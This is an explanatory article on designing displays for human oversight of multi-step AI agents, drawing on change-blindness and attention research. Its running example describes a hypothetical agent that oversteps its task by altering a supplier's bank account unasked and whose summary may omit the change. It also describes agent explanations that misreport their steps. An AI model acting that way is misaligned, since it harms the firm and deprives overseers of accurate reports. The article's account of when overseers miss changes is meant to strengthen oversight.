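# Interface design for human oversight of multi-step AI agent actions

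## What an overseer of an AI agent sees and has to notice

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. Most current agents combine a large language model with tools that let it open web pages, edit files, run code and send messages. While a chatbot returns an answer for the user to read, an agent also changes files, records and accounts, and it may make dozens of changes before anyone looks. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the agent does wrong. Overseers usually see an agent's actions only through a display, so the display's design affects what they can notice.

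A run is everything an agent does on one assignment. Suppose an accountant at a small firm asks an agent to reconcile the month's supplier invoices by matching each one with an order and a payment and listing whatever doesn't match. The run takes 40 steps. For the first 22, the agent reads the ledger, opens invoices and fills in a spreadsheet. The last invoice it opens, from a packaging supplier, has an unfamiliar bank account number. At step 23, the agent replaces the account number in the supplier's record in the accounting system with the one on the invoice, though nobody asked it to change the record. It then returns to matching and reports at step 40 that it has finished. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the firm's next payment to that supplier will go to the fraudster. The supplier may also simply have changed banks, and nothing in the run shows which happened.

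### Long runs and human judgment

The length of a run matters because early mistakes can affect later steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that an agent's success depends on a sequence of correct actions, so a small early error, such as a misread file, can compound into something expensive or irreversible. A longer run also gives the overseer more to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach the answer, and checking how they got there would have meant reading a 7,230-word log.

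The best-known measure of how much work an agent can complete is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts an agent will complete half the time. METR updated the measure in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

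That horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. An overseer therefore has fewer actions to review, but the results of what would be days of human work arrive in a fraction of the time. Estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks have also mostly been tidy ones that a program can score. For OpenAI's own research work, the company's *Research acceleration* puts the share of tasks that agents complete unaided at 35% in October 2026, for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

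A person still has to check the agent's work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. In the invoice run, the spreadsheet could be perfect while the harm is in a record that the accountant had no reason to open.

Developers also use human judgments of model outputs, including agents' actions, to train the models. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the causes of systematic error in this training signal. Systematic errors are worse here than random ones, which partly cancel out over many judgments. For example, if nearly all raters overlook changes outside the file they are checking, training can reward runs that contain such changes.

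An auditor may have to review activity that is almost all fine, and UK AISI observe that it is difficult to stay alert for a rare failure under those conditions. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its overseer grows complacent.

### Before, during and after the run

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three stages: steering, monitoring and auditing. Before the run, the overseer steers the agent by defining the task, limiting which files and services it can reach, revising its plan and deciding which actions will need permission. While the agent acts, the overseer monitors it and can still pause or redirect it. Afterwards, the overseer audits the run, using outputs and records to work out whether the agent did the work properly.

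Steering could have prevented step 23. If the accountant had let the agent read supplier records but not edit them, it could not have changed the bank details. But she would have had to think of supplier records in advance. Passi and Singh observed scientists in a computational biology laboratory arguing over a similar problem. A sparse instruction left the agent to choose its own method, sometimes based on wrong assumptions, but writing a full one came close to doing the agent's work for it.

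Passi and Singh hold that oversight requires four things, whichever moment the overseer chooses: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. In the products they examined, builders mostly emphasised intervention and sometimes control. They gave less weight to knowledge and observation, though the ability to intervene is of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to do so. One reason for this emphasis is that a confirmation box is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

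Their fieldwork supports the claims about auditing more directly than those about monitoring, because the laboratory's team ran agents on set tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. Monitoring is plausibly even harder, since the overseer must interpret the same mass of detail while it is changing.

### Five displays of step 23

A live view shows the agent's screen or workspace while it acts. The accountant would see the supplier's record open, the digits in one field change, and the record close, perhaps within a second or two. She would have to be watching at that moment to see this, and the view would not make the change stand out from the routine steps around it.

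An approval prompt lets the overseer allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Here it would appear between steps 22 and 23 if the agent were set to ask before editing supplier records. A prompt that shows the old account number beside the new one gives the accountant something to compare, while one that reads only "Update supplier record?" does not. Each additional prompt also takes time and attention.

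After the run, the accountant could open the trace, which records the plan, the actions, the agent's explanations and any screenshots. Step 23 would be one of 40 entries, showing the name of the tool, the value the agent wrote and possibly an explanation such as "corrected supplier details to match invoice". Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own steps are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect.

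A diff shows the differences between two versions of a file or other object. A diff of the supplier's record would show only the old and new account numbers. It would not show that the change happened at step 23 or that an invoice prompted it. A diff of the reconciliation spreadsheet alone would not show the bank details at all.

The agent's final summary describes the run, usually in a few sentences. It might read "Matched 61 invoices and flagged 3 for review", without mentioning the change to the supplier's record. It might add "updated one supplier's details", which is true but easy to overlook. To show the accountant clearly what changed, the summary would have to name the supplier and the field.

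### Hidden changes and unnoticed ones

The accountant could miss the alteration at step 23 in two ways. If she reads only the first of those summaries, she won't see it because the summary leaves it out. If she scrolls through the trace, she could pass entry 23 without noticing the alteration shown there.

The distinction comes from Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld's *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024). They point out that much design advice focuses on letting users dismiss or undo an AI system's choices, but users can only undo a choice after noticing it, and they also need enough context to judge it.

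Their clearest example of a hidden choice is a web search. Glassman looked up how the chance of having twins varies with the mother's age, and Google's generated answer listed rates of between 5.1% and 6.9% for several age brackets over 35. A second automatic answer on the page gave the same numbers from the same source. Only when she opened that source did she find that the figures covered women who had used assisted reproduction, and that the rate for women under 35, which both answers left out, was higher still. Nothing on the results page could have alerted her to this. When she searched for folate in pregnancy, by contrast, two extracted answers visibly differed by a factor of ten, so she checked the sources and learned that the higher dose was for higher-risk pregnancies.

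An overseer can fail to notice information even when it is visible. Glassman and colleagues cite inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attention is on something else. For example, an accountant who is checking whether amounts match may miss an unexpected bank account number.

Hidden and unnoticed alterations need different fixes. The interface has to start showing the hidden ones, but adding detail around an alteration that is already displayed may make it even harder to notice. Glassman and colleagues argue that an AI system asked to point out its own doubtful choices can be confidently wrong about those too. They present one design that they judge fully meets their standard. It keeps the whole document legible instead of summarizing it, and varies the visual emphasis of individual words so that a reader can skim and still find what the system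 played down. This removes the hidden omissions, though a hurried reader can still miss a faint word.

### Abrupt and gradual presentation

A designer who includes a change in the display has to decide how it appears. Abrupt presentation shows the new state with no intermediate states, so a new number instantly replaces the old one in the supplier's field. This sudden change produces a transient, a brief local visual signal that tends to draw attention to its location.

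"Gradual" can refer to a smooth transition or to stepwise presentation. A smooth transition shows one change through intermediate frames over seconds, as when the old account number fades out while the new one fades in. Stepwise presentation shows the many changes of a run one step at a time, so that the accountant goes through step 22, then step 23, but each change may still appear as abruptly as before.

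A display can be stepwise, smooth, or both. A replay of the invoice run could be stepwise but not smooth, jumping abruptly from each step to the next. An animation could instead morph the supplier's record smoothly from its state before the run to its state after it, without showing any steps. A live view is roughly stepwise, at the agent's pace, and most individual changes in it are abrupt. A replay can let the overseer set the pace. Evidence that people miss slow fades therefore does little to settle whether they should review a run in steps.

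Neither choice guarantees that the overseer compares the old state with the new. People often miss a visible difference between an earlier and a later view. This is called change blindness, and it can occur when something interrupts the view or when the change is too slow to produce a transient (a sudden visual signal).

### The overseer's five tasks

Whether a display is good depends on what the overseer must do with it. For step 23 the work divides as follows.

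| Task | What the overseer must do | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Realise that something differs from before | Something in the supplier records is no longer as it was |
| Locate it | Find where the difference is | The account number field of the packaging supplier's record |
| Estimate its extent | Say how much changed | One field in one record, or forty records |
| Reconstruct events | Work out what happened, in what order and how one step led to another | The agent opened the invoice at step 22, then copied its account number into the record at step 23 |
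| Judge correctness | Decide whether the change was right | Whether the number really belongs to the supplier, and whether the agent had any business changing it |

An overseer who succeeds at one task can still fail at the others. The accountant may use a diff to find the altered field in a second and still be unable to judge whether the change is correct, because she would have to call the supplier to find out. Reconstructing every step from the trace may not help her judge it either.

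A reviewer who judges an agent's work by its output alone can miss a faulty method, as a case from the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied shows. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. It instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The team found the error only when it reconstructed how the agent had reached its numbers.

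In the same laboratory, the lead researcher used a much smaller display to check a different analysis, which labels when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The plot then still looks plausible and gives him little help in judging whether each label matches the right frame.

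## Experiments in which slow or interrupted changes go unnoticed

Since the 1990s, psychologists have found many conditions in which people fail to notice a large change in front of their eyes, even when they know a change is coming and are looking for it. Most people expect such a change to catch their attention. Ordinary software often creates these conditions, for example when a page reloads just as a value changes, a colour fades in slowly, or the viewer is busy checking something else.

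### How people notice a sudden change

Noticing a sudden change takes three steps. The change produces a transient, which stands out because everything around it stays the same. The transient automatically draws the viewer's attention to that place, and the viewer can then compare what is there now with what they remember.

The last step depends on memory. If the accountant's attention reaches the account number field just after the switch, she sees only the new digits. She may know that something flickered, but she can say what changed only if she had already taken in the old digits.

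People are very good at spotting a sudden change in a picture when nothing interrupts their view. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) checked this before running the main experiments in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*. Nine people saw a photograph for a quarter of a second, then an altered version replaced it with no gap, and they clicked on the place that had changed. They found 97% of the changes in which an object appeared or disappeared, and 92% of the colour changes. Simons and colleagues attributed most of the misses to blinks and eye movements that coincided with the swap.

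### Interruptions that hide the moment of change

An eye movement can hide a change because the whole image smears across the retina, creating signals everywhere that keep the local one from standing out. The flicker method, which Rensink, O'Regan and Clark introduced in 1997, recreates this effect by alternating a photograph with an altered copy and showing a blank screen for about a tenth of a second between them. The difference is obvious without the blank, but when it is included, people who are actively searching can need many alternations to find even a large change. They do better when the change is in a part of the picture that other viewers have rated as especially interesting.

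A blank screen could cause these misses by erasing the first picture from the viewer's memory or by leaving nothing to direct attention to the change. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999), in *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'*, separated these explanations by keeping the picture on the screen throughout. As the change occurred, a few small, high-contrast shapes appeared elsewhere on the picture, like mud hitting a car windscreen, without covering the part that changed. Anyone who knew where to look could see the change happen. Viewers who didn't know still missed large changes, although Simons and colleagues note in a review that they needed fewer alternations than with a blank screen. A distraction elsewhere is therefore enough to cause misses, and hiding the change itself makes it somewhat harder to notice.

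The effect also occurs with films and in face-to-face conversation. Levin and Simons made a short film in which a different person in different clothes replaced the main actor after a cut, and some viewers didn't notice. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people often failed to notice when someone else replaced the stranger they were talking to.

Change blindness also occurs on phone screens. Brock, Quigley and Kristensson, in *Change Blindness in Proximity-Aware Mobile Interfaces*, cite an earlier study by Davies and Beeharee, whose participants looked for changes in a grid of app icons. They caught 93% of the changes when nothing interrupted the view, but 21% when the screen switched between portrait and landscape at the moment of the change. They also missed more changes when the grid held more icons.

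Many of an agent's on-screen actions come with interruptions like these. In a live view of a web agent, each new page redraws the whole window. If the agent types one delivery address into a form and the confirmation page shows another, no local transient draws the viewer's attention to the difference. A notification that opens in a corner just as a field changes would have the same effect as a mudsplash. Participants in these experiments weren't watching an agent, but the explanation doesn't depend on what redraws the screen.

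### Changes too slow to attract attention

Until 2000, every published demonstration of change blindness used an interruption. Researchers assumed that without one, a change in an otherwise still picture would always attract attention. Simons and colleagues tested this assumption with gradual changes and no interruption.

Participants watched 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into an altered version of itself. In the first experiment, a single object, such as a chimney, faded into or out of the scene. In the second, an object or region changed colour. Each film had 144 frames, so the change looked continuous. Participants knew what kind of change to expect, searched for it throughout, and clicked on its location at the end.

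A separate group saw the first photograph for just over 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered photograph. Another group saw only one photograph of each pair and guessed what the experimenters might alter, to measure how many correct clicks come from guesswork. Each group had only 11 to 13 people.

| How the change appeared | Object added or removed | Colour changed |
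|---|---|---|
| Instant swap with no interruption | 97% found | 92% found |
| 12-second dissolve | 64% found | 31% found |
| Swap across a blank screen | 57% found | 41% found |
| No change shown, location guessed | 16% correct | 20% correct |

When the changes were slowed down, viewers therefore missed about a third of the object changes and well over half of the colour changes that they could have found in an instant swap. Even these figures understate the loss, because viewers who missed a change could still guess it correctly. If they guessed as well as the guessing group, viewers really saw about 57% of the object fades and only about 14% of the colour fades. This correction is rough, but it shows that little of the colour result may reflect actual detection.

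For objects, the difference between the dissolve and the blank screen could have been chance. For colours, people did worse when they could watch the change happen than when a blank screen hid it. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with 12 people in each group, so it calls for some caution. The reversal between object and colour changes had stronger statistical support.

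Simons and colleagues had predicted that a gradual change in color would be harder to notice than an object gradually appearing or disappearing. A half-faded chimney is transparent, which looks wrong in a photograph and alerts the viewer, but a wall halfway between two shades of green looks ordinary. By the same reasoning, a user might notice one account number cross-fading into another because the overlapping digits are illegible partway through, while a spreadsheet cell that slowly changes from white to pale yellow looks normal throughout.

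In the first experiment, the changed region covered from 0.4% to 9.5% of the picture, and its size had no significant relation to how often people found the change. A larger change in contrast or colour didn't help either. Designers therefore can't assume that people will notice a slow change because it is big, at least within that range of sizes.

Simons and colleagues suggest that the viewers' expectations contributed. People who know that a blank screen is coming realise that they will have to remember the picture, so they study it. People who watch a continuous film may expect the change to attract their attention, and so memorise very little. Simons and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but one participant in a pilot study behaved in a way that fits it. Partway through, she worked out that she would do better if she studied each picture at the start of the film, closed her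 eyes until the end, and then compared. If the explanation is right, an overseer who watches an agent's screen continuously could be less inclined to memorise the state of a record than one who knows that she will have to compare two versions of it.

### Later experiments on slow changes

The original groups were small, but a much larger series of experiments has since confirmed the basic finding. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, made 20-second videos from cartoon scenes. A large central object or surface, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds. One to three other things in the scene each changed over one second, such as a rocket tilting the other way.

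In the main test, 923 people each watched one video online and then described any changes they had noticed. They reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. Almost nobody reported a slow change from yellow to orange, while about a quarter reported one from blue to yellow. Viewers could tell yellow from orange, since nearly 80% reported the same change when it happened quickly.

To check whether the quick changes had distracted people from the slow one, Frey and colleagues showed 58 people three videos each with no quick changes. The viewers still reported only 4 of the 174 slow changes. People didn't learn to spot them either. When 82 participants watched five videos in a row and answered the question after each one, three noticed a slow change, and none noticed more than one.

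The figures close to zero describe some of the hardest cases, because the researchers limited the repeated test to videos whose slow change nobody had caught in the first experiment. They also designed all the scenes to produce the effect. The participants worked online without supervision and missed about half of the quick changes, which suggests that some of them weren't trying very hard.

Frey and colleagues made the quick changes last one second because they reasoned that viewers would find these easier to describe than instant changes. Viewers may notice an instant change without knowing how the scene looked before. Frey and colleagues didn't compare the two directly, but the idea gives some support to using short, smooth interface transitions that also mark what is changing, unlike the slow, unmarked fades in these experiments.

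In a companion paper, *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested what viewers remember of a change they have missed. They covered the scene as soon as the video ended, then showed it again with an object, such as the car, in a particular colour. Participants had to say whether it matched what they had seen just before the cover appeared. The cover was sometimes plain grey, which leaves brief visual memory mostly intact, and sometimes a busy cartoon, which overwrites that memory and leaves only what lasts longer.

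After a grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the starting colour. After a cartoon cover, they accepted the starting, middle and final colours at similar rates, and mainly rejected a colour from the opposite side of the colour wheel. When the researchers explicitly asked 417 participants about changes, 96.6% had missed the slow change, even though they had just answered a question about the object that changed.

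These results suggest that a viewer has a precise memory of the last few moments, which new input keeps replacing, and a longer-lasting memory that is too vague to separate yellow from orange. Earlier work on interrupted changes found that people sometimes remember both versions accurately but fail to compare them. For slow changes, comparing might not help, because neither memory records the starting colour precisely enough. The evidence for two distinct memories is not conclusive, since the difference between the two kinds of cover was statistically clear in the first experiment but not in the larger second one. Frey and colleagues also note that they had not tested whether viewers notice a slow change between two very different colours, as they should if vague memory is the limit.

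Account numbers differ from colours in that a person can read them out and remember them as words. But an accountant who has glanced at an account number without reading it is unlikely to remember it better than these viewers remembered the car. If the display keeps the old value next to the new one, she doesn't have to remember it.

### Movement, and a map on a moving tablet

Movement can also hide a change. In *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change* (2011), Suchow and Alvarez arranged coloured dots in a ring and made every dot change colour continually. The changes were obvious while the ring stood still, but when it rotated, the dots seemed to stop changing, although they were changing as fast as before. This effect, called motion silencing, also occurred with changes of brightness, size and shape. Neither distraction nor surprise explains it, because viewers were attending to the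 dots and knew that they were changing. A log whose entries update while it scrolls also combines movement and change, but lines of text are very different from a ring of dots, and the size of any such effect in a log is unknown.

At the CHI 2018 conference on human-computer interaction, Brock and colleagues presented experiments that combined movement and slow change in something closer to a real interface. They studied displays that adapt to the distance between the screen and the viewer's face. For example, a navigation app might show a simple arrow at arm's length and add street names as the user brings the device closer. The paper's examples are phones, but the experiments used a 7-inch tablet showing a map.

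In the first experiment, 16 people recruited on a university campus looked for changes in the map. In each change, one road, symbol or label faded out. In half of the 20 trials, participants held the tablet still, and the fade took 0.8 seconds. In the other half, they moved the tablet away from their face and back, and the distance controlled the fade, which reversed on the way back. Cameras tracked the tablet and the participant's head. The researchers set the 0.8 seconds to match the average duration when people moved the tablet at a comfortable speed.

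Participants made errors on 43% of the trials with a moving tablet (95% confidence interval 33% to 52%) and 29% of the trials with a still one (21% to 38%). The difference of 13.7 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly half, was statistically significant but not overwhelming (F(1,15) = 5.69, p < 0.05, partial eta squared 0.275). The experiment can't separate the effects of the display's movement and the effort of moving it, but Brock and colleagues suggest that a robotic arm could make this possible.

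The second experiment compared fades with instant changes. Another 16 people moved the tablet through 72 trials, of which 24 had a fade, 24 had an instant change and 24 had no change. This time the researchers used stronger colours to make the task a little easier.

| Size of the changed item | Errors with a fade | Errors with an instant change |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 66% | 51% |
| Medium | 58% | 33% |
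| Large | 66% | 41% |
| All sizes | 64% | 42% |

People gave a wrong answer on only 6% of the trials without a change, so they weren't claiming to see changes everywhere. The 22-point gap between fades and instant changes was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The paper also reports a very large overall effect size, 0.872, but this includes the trials without a change, where the low error rate inflates it. It therefore doesn't measure the difference between fades and instant changes alone. As with the photographs, changes to larger items were not reliably easier to notice.

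An error rate of 42% for instant changes is high, given that people looking at a still picture catch nearly all of them. Brock and colleagues think that the tablet's movement interferes with the transient. They compare their figures with detection rates of 93% on a still phone and 64% for slow dissolves in photographs, and conclude that movement makes detection much worse than earlier work would predict. That comparison is weak because the pictures, tasks and scoring all differed. Even within the paper, error rates for fades on a moving tablet rose from 43% in the first experiment to 64% in the second, despite the stronger colours. The comparisons within each experiment are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute percentages. Everyone in the second experiment was moving the tablet, so its results don't show how large the gap between fades and instant changes would be on a desk monitor.

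A fade of around 0.8 seconds counts as gradual here, while Frey and colleagues used one-second changes as their quick, noticeable ones. How slow a change must be to go unnoticed depends on what else is moving, what the change looks like halfway through and where the viewer is looking, so there is no fixed threshold in seconds.

Brock and colleagues advise designers not to show important changes gradually, especially when the device may be moving. They also suggest deliberately using gradual changes to make unimportant updates less obtrusive. This is convenient for oversight but also risky, because a designer who fades in the agent's changes they consider unimportant is choosing what the overseer is unlikely to see.

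### What the viewer is busy with

In all of these experiments on photographs, cartoons and maps, the participants' only job was to find changes. An overseer usually has another job too, and people concentrating on one task can miss other things in plain view. In the best-known demonstration of this effect, called inattentional blindness, Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between players wearing one colour of shirt. A person in a gorilla costume walked through the game, and about half of the viewers failed to see it. In later work by Most and colleagues, people tracked some of the shapes moving on a screen while an unexpected cross drifted past. They were more likely to notice the cross if it resembled the shapes they were tracking.

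The gorilla had nothing to do with counting passes, whereas an agent's error is more likely to affect an object the overseer is already handling, such as a supplier's record she has open for another reason. *What you see is what you need* (Triesch, Ballard and colleagues, 2003) tested a similar situation by changing an object while people were using it.

The 59 participants wore virtual-reality goggles and sorted bricks onto two conveyor belts. The bricks were 8 or 10 centimetres tall, a difference people could easily see. Each participant moved 100 bricks, and on about one move in ten the brick changed height in mid-air. The change usually coincided with the quick eye movement from the pick-up area to the belts, which masked the brief visual signal that a change normally produces. Devices on the thumb and forefinger simulated the feel of the bricks, but because people gripped each brick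 by its front and back, they couldn't feel its height change.

Nobody told the participants that bricks might change. The experimenters said the software was new and asked them to report anything unusual. Each person followed one of three sorting rules, which differed in when a brick's height mattered.

| Sorting rule | When height mattered | Reported no change while sorting | Reported no change in a final questionnaire | Average changes missed before noticing one |
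|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take bricks from front to back and put them all on the near belt | Never | 88% of people | 53% | At least 7.2 |
| Take tall bricks first, then short ones, and put them all on the near belt | At pick-up | 45% | 27% | At least 6.5 |
| Take tall bricks first and put them on the near belt, then put short ones on the far belt | At pick-up and put-down | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |

The middle row is surprising. These people had to look at each brick's height to choose it, only a moment before the height changed. Yet nearly half never reported a change, because the height no longer affected what they did once they had picked the brick up. Those who also needed the height to choose a belt noticed far more.

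Eye tracking, which worked well enough for 44 of the 59 participants, showed a similar pattern of gaze under all three rules. Some participants missed changes even while their eyes were following the brick. People who noticed one change didn't reliably notice later ones. They still missed an average of 1.5 later changes under the third rule and 5.7 under the first, though only a few people in the first-rule group had noticed any.

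Triesch and colleagues conclude that vision extracts information "just in time", when the current action needs it. They acknowledge that a more complicated rule might instead make people more alert in general. Their experiment can't exclude this explanation, because the rule that used height most was also the most complicated. A fair test would add complexity unrelated to the bricks' appearance.

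The difference between the last two columns of percentages points to another problem. Under the first rule, some people had noticed bricks changing but said nothing at the time, in some cases because they thought it didn't matter. An overseer could likewise notice an odd step and let it pass because it seemed irrelevant to the task.

*Task Demands Control Acquisition and Storage of Visual Information* (Droll, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2005) reports a follow-up in which 72 people knew that any brick might change its colour, width, height or texture, and were to drop any changed brick into a virtual bin. Despite this warning, they detected few changes, and the number still depended on whether the changed feature mattered for picking the brick up and putting it down. The way they sorted the changed bricks suggests that they often remembered an outdated feature.

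On trials without a change, participants chose the wrong brick or belt less than 1% of the time. Accuracy on the assigned job is therefore weak evidence of whether the same person would have caught an unexpected change. The eye movements also fit the idea of looking just in time. After reading the rule for where a brick should go, participants looked back at the brick 29% of the time if the rule used a feature they hadn't needed before, and 19% of the time if it used the feature they had already checked.

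### From photographs and bricks to an agent's display

An overseer has less warning than most of these participants, but more than the brick sorters in the experiment by Triesch and colleagues. She knows that the agent changes things, but not which change will be wrong, and perhaps not which files or records it will touch. Brock and colleagues expect people who are also doing another task to miss far more than their participants did, which would make the measured rates too optimistic for oversight. But an overseer can often pause, scroll back or reopen a record, while most of these participants could look only once. The percentages can't be applied to an agent's display, where the true rates could be higher or lower.

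None of the displays marked the change with a highlight, a label or a copy of the old value beside the new one. The results are therefore a good reason not to fade an important field from one value to another without marking the change, or to rely on someone noticing a brief change in a live view. They aren't evidence against an animation that highlights what it is changing. They are also weak evidence about diffs, which show both versions on the screen, so the viewer doesn't have to catch the change as it happens or remember the old version.

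The changes were also simpler than many that an overseer has to catch. A viewer can see that a chimney is missing by looking at the right part of the roof, but a bank account number with four changed digits looks like any other until someone reads it. The experiments measured whether people could notice a change and, in most cases, find it. They did not test whether people could judge if the change was correct, and people who review code sometimes accept errors that they have looked at directly.

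The brick experiments bear most directly on how to set up an overseer's work. An accountant matching invoice amounts with payments doesn't need the account number, much like the people who put every brick on the near belt. Telling her to watch for anything odd resembles the instruction that Triesch and colleagues gave, and under that rule 88% of the sorters reported nothing while they worked. If, when the agent wants to change the number, the interface instead asks her to confirm where the next payment will go, she needs the number to decide. The sorting results suggest that she would then be more likely to notice the change, though nobody in these experiments tested that with an agent.

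## A list of past changes for radar operators

If a computer records each change, a person who was looking elsewhere can find out about it later. Harvey Smallman, Mark St. John and colleagues at Pacific Science & Engineering in San Diego used this idea in CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a tool for naval radar operators. The operators watch a map of moving aircraft for signs that one may threaten their ship, such as a turn towards it or a sudden descent. CHEX detects these changes and adds them to a list beside the map.

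### How the list works

Each row gives the time of a change, the aircraft's identification number and a short description. The operator can sort the rows by time, aircraft or type of change. Clicking a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights every other row about it, and clicking an aircraft highlights its rows. The map shows no extra marks until the operator asks for one.

According to St. John and Smallman's *Getting Back Up to Speed* (2006), an operator without such a tool has to compare the map with her memory of it after looking away. Because the aircraft have moved, she must first match each symbol to an aircraft she remembers. With a list, the software stores the earlier state and makes the comparison. The operator still has to notice a new row, decide which rows to read first and work out what each change means.

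The software also needs rules for what to list, since aircraft positions change constantly. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John (2005) suggest basing the rules on what operators care about. For example, an operator might only want to know when an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet. Their experiments assumed the software could detect such changes and tested how best to display them.

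In the first experiment, from 2003, undergraduates looked for the most threatening changes among 13 or 40 aircraft, both while watching the map and after doing mental arithmetic. Those who had only the map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They also overestimated their ability, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task.

Other participants had some form of list. A plain chronological list improved performance, although its users had to find each aircraft on the map themselves. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft didn't improve it further. Smallman and St. John had expected the circles to do badly because they clutter the map and all look the same. CHEX did best, and on the crowded map its users identified changes 40% faster than people who had the circles. CHEX differed from the plain list in both its sorting and its links to the map, so the result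 doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Reading a list or watching a replay

Operators can also catch up on missed changes by watching them again. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) compared CHEX with instant replay. They had found that many people, including design professionals, expected instant replay to work well.

Their 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, each with about 36 significant changes. They reported a change by clicking on the aircraft and then on the attribute that had changed, such as its altitude. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Pressing the replay button took the map back to the start of the latest interruption and played events at 20 times normal speed until the map caught up with the present,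 so a two-minute gap took six seconds to replay.

Each participant used one of five displays. The percentages below come from Smallman and St. John, who reviewed the experiment alongside their earlier one.

| Display | Help with finding changes | Significant changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | None | 60% |
| Plain replay | Missed events shown again at high speed | 60% |
| Replay with markers | A red triangle on each changed aircraft, visible only during the replay | Nearly 80% |
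| Markers on the live map | A red triangle that stayed until the user reported the change | More than with either replay |
| CHEX | A row for each significant change | 100% |

People with the list were also the fastest. After an interruption, they took an average of 10 seconds to report each change, compared with 23 seconds for people with only the map and 32 seconds for people with the plain replay. For changes that happened while people were watching, the averages were 1, 17 and 22 seconds, in the same order. People with the plain replay were slower than people with only the map and found no more changes.

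A replay makes the user search again for a change among dozens of moving symbols, which now move much faster. The user cannot watch the present situation during the replay, so St. John and Smallman point out that it effectively makes the interruption longer. Even at normal speed, people with only the map missed 30% of the changes that happened in front of them.

People who had the markers on the live map missed few changes but made more errors than any other group when they reported what had changed. The triangular marker showed them which aircraft to look at, and they often guessed what had changed from the aircraft's current state. People who had the list could read what had changed, and they made the fewest errors.

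St. John and colleagues counted how often participants used the replay, rather than asking which display they preferred. Use didn't fall as the experiment went on. People with the plain version used it 31 to 34 times per scenario, about six times as often as there were interruptions. The researchers took this as misplaced faith in a lifelike display, but these participants had no other tool, so their behaviour shows only that they kept trying the one they had. Participants did rate workload, and they found the list and the live markers less demanding than the other displays.

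CHEX's developers ran the experiment in which it got a perfect score, with an average of seven people per display. The list contained every significant change that participants had to report and nothing else, so it was close to an answer sheet. The replay was also unusually hard to follow. The experiment did not test a different tool, a stepwise replay that stops at each change and names it.

### The same list alongside other work

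St. John and Smallman also tried a version of CHEX for team messages during a mission. This time a different design worked better, with new messages shown on the map immediately rather than opened on request. They suggest that extra clutter may be worthwhile when someone has just returned from an interruption, because their main job is to catch up. During live monitoring, the same clutter competes with other work.

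Participants in the early CHEX experiments had to do little besides find changes. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) tested a copy of the tool on people who had several tasks at once. In their simulation, 51 students at Université Laval in Quebec did the work of a tactical coordinator on a Canadian navy frigate.

Participants classified each aircraft as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile by counting how many of five threatening attributes it had, such as a low altitude or a detected weapon. They rated how soon each hostile aircraft would reach the ship and fired missiles to stop it. They also had to watch for aircraft that became hostile later, because each aircraft's radar colour showed only their own earlier classification.

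Each student completed 16 four-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained 33 changes, eight of them critical because an aircraft turned hostile. An aircraft visibly changed speed or direction when it turned hostile, but harmless aircraft sometimes did so too. For 25 students, a list to the right of the radar recorded all 33 changes, but it made no sound and did not mark the critical ones. The other 26 students had no list.

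In another experiment, 39 different students used the same simulation, but their only job was to press a button whenever an aircraft turned hostile. About half of them had the list.

| Measure | Several jobs at once | Detecting changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 14.9% with the list, 13.2% without; no significant difference | Significantly fewer with the list |
| Speed of detection | No significant difference | Faster with the list |
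| Changes missed despite being looked at | More with the list | Fewer with the list |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 7.2 with the list, 6.3 without | 6.0 with the list, 7.2 without |
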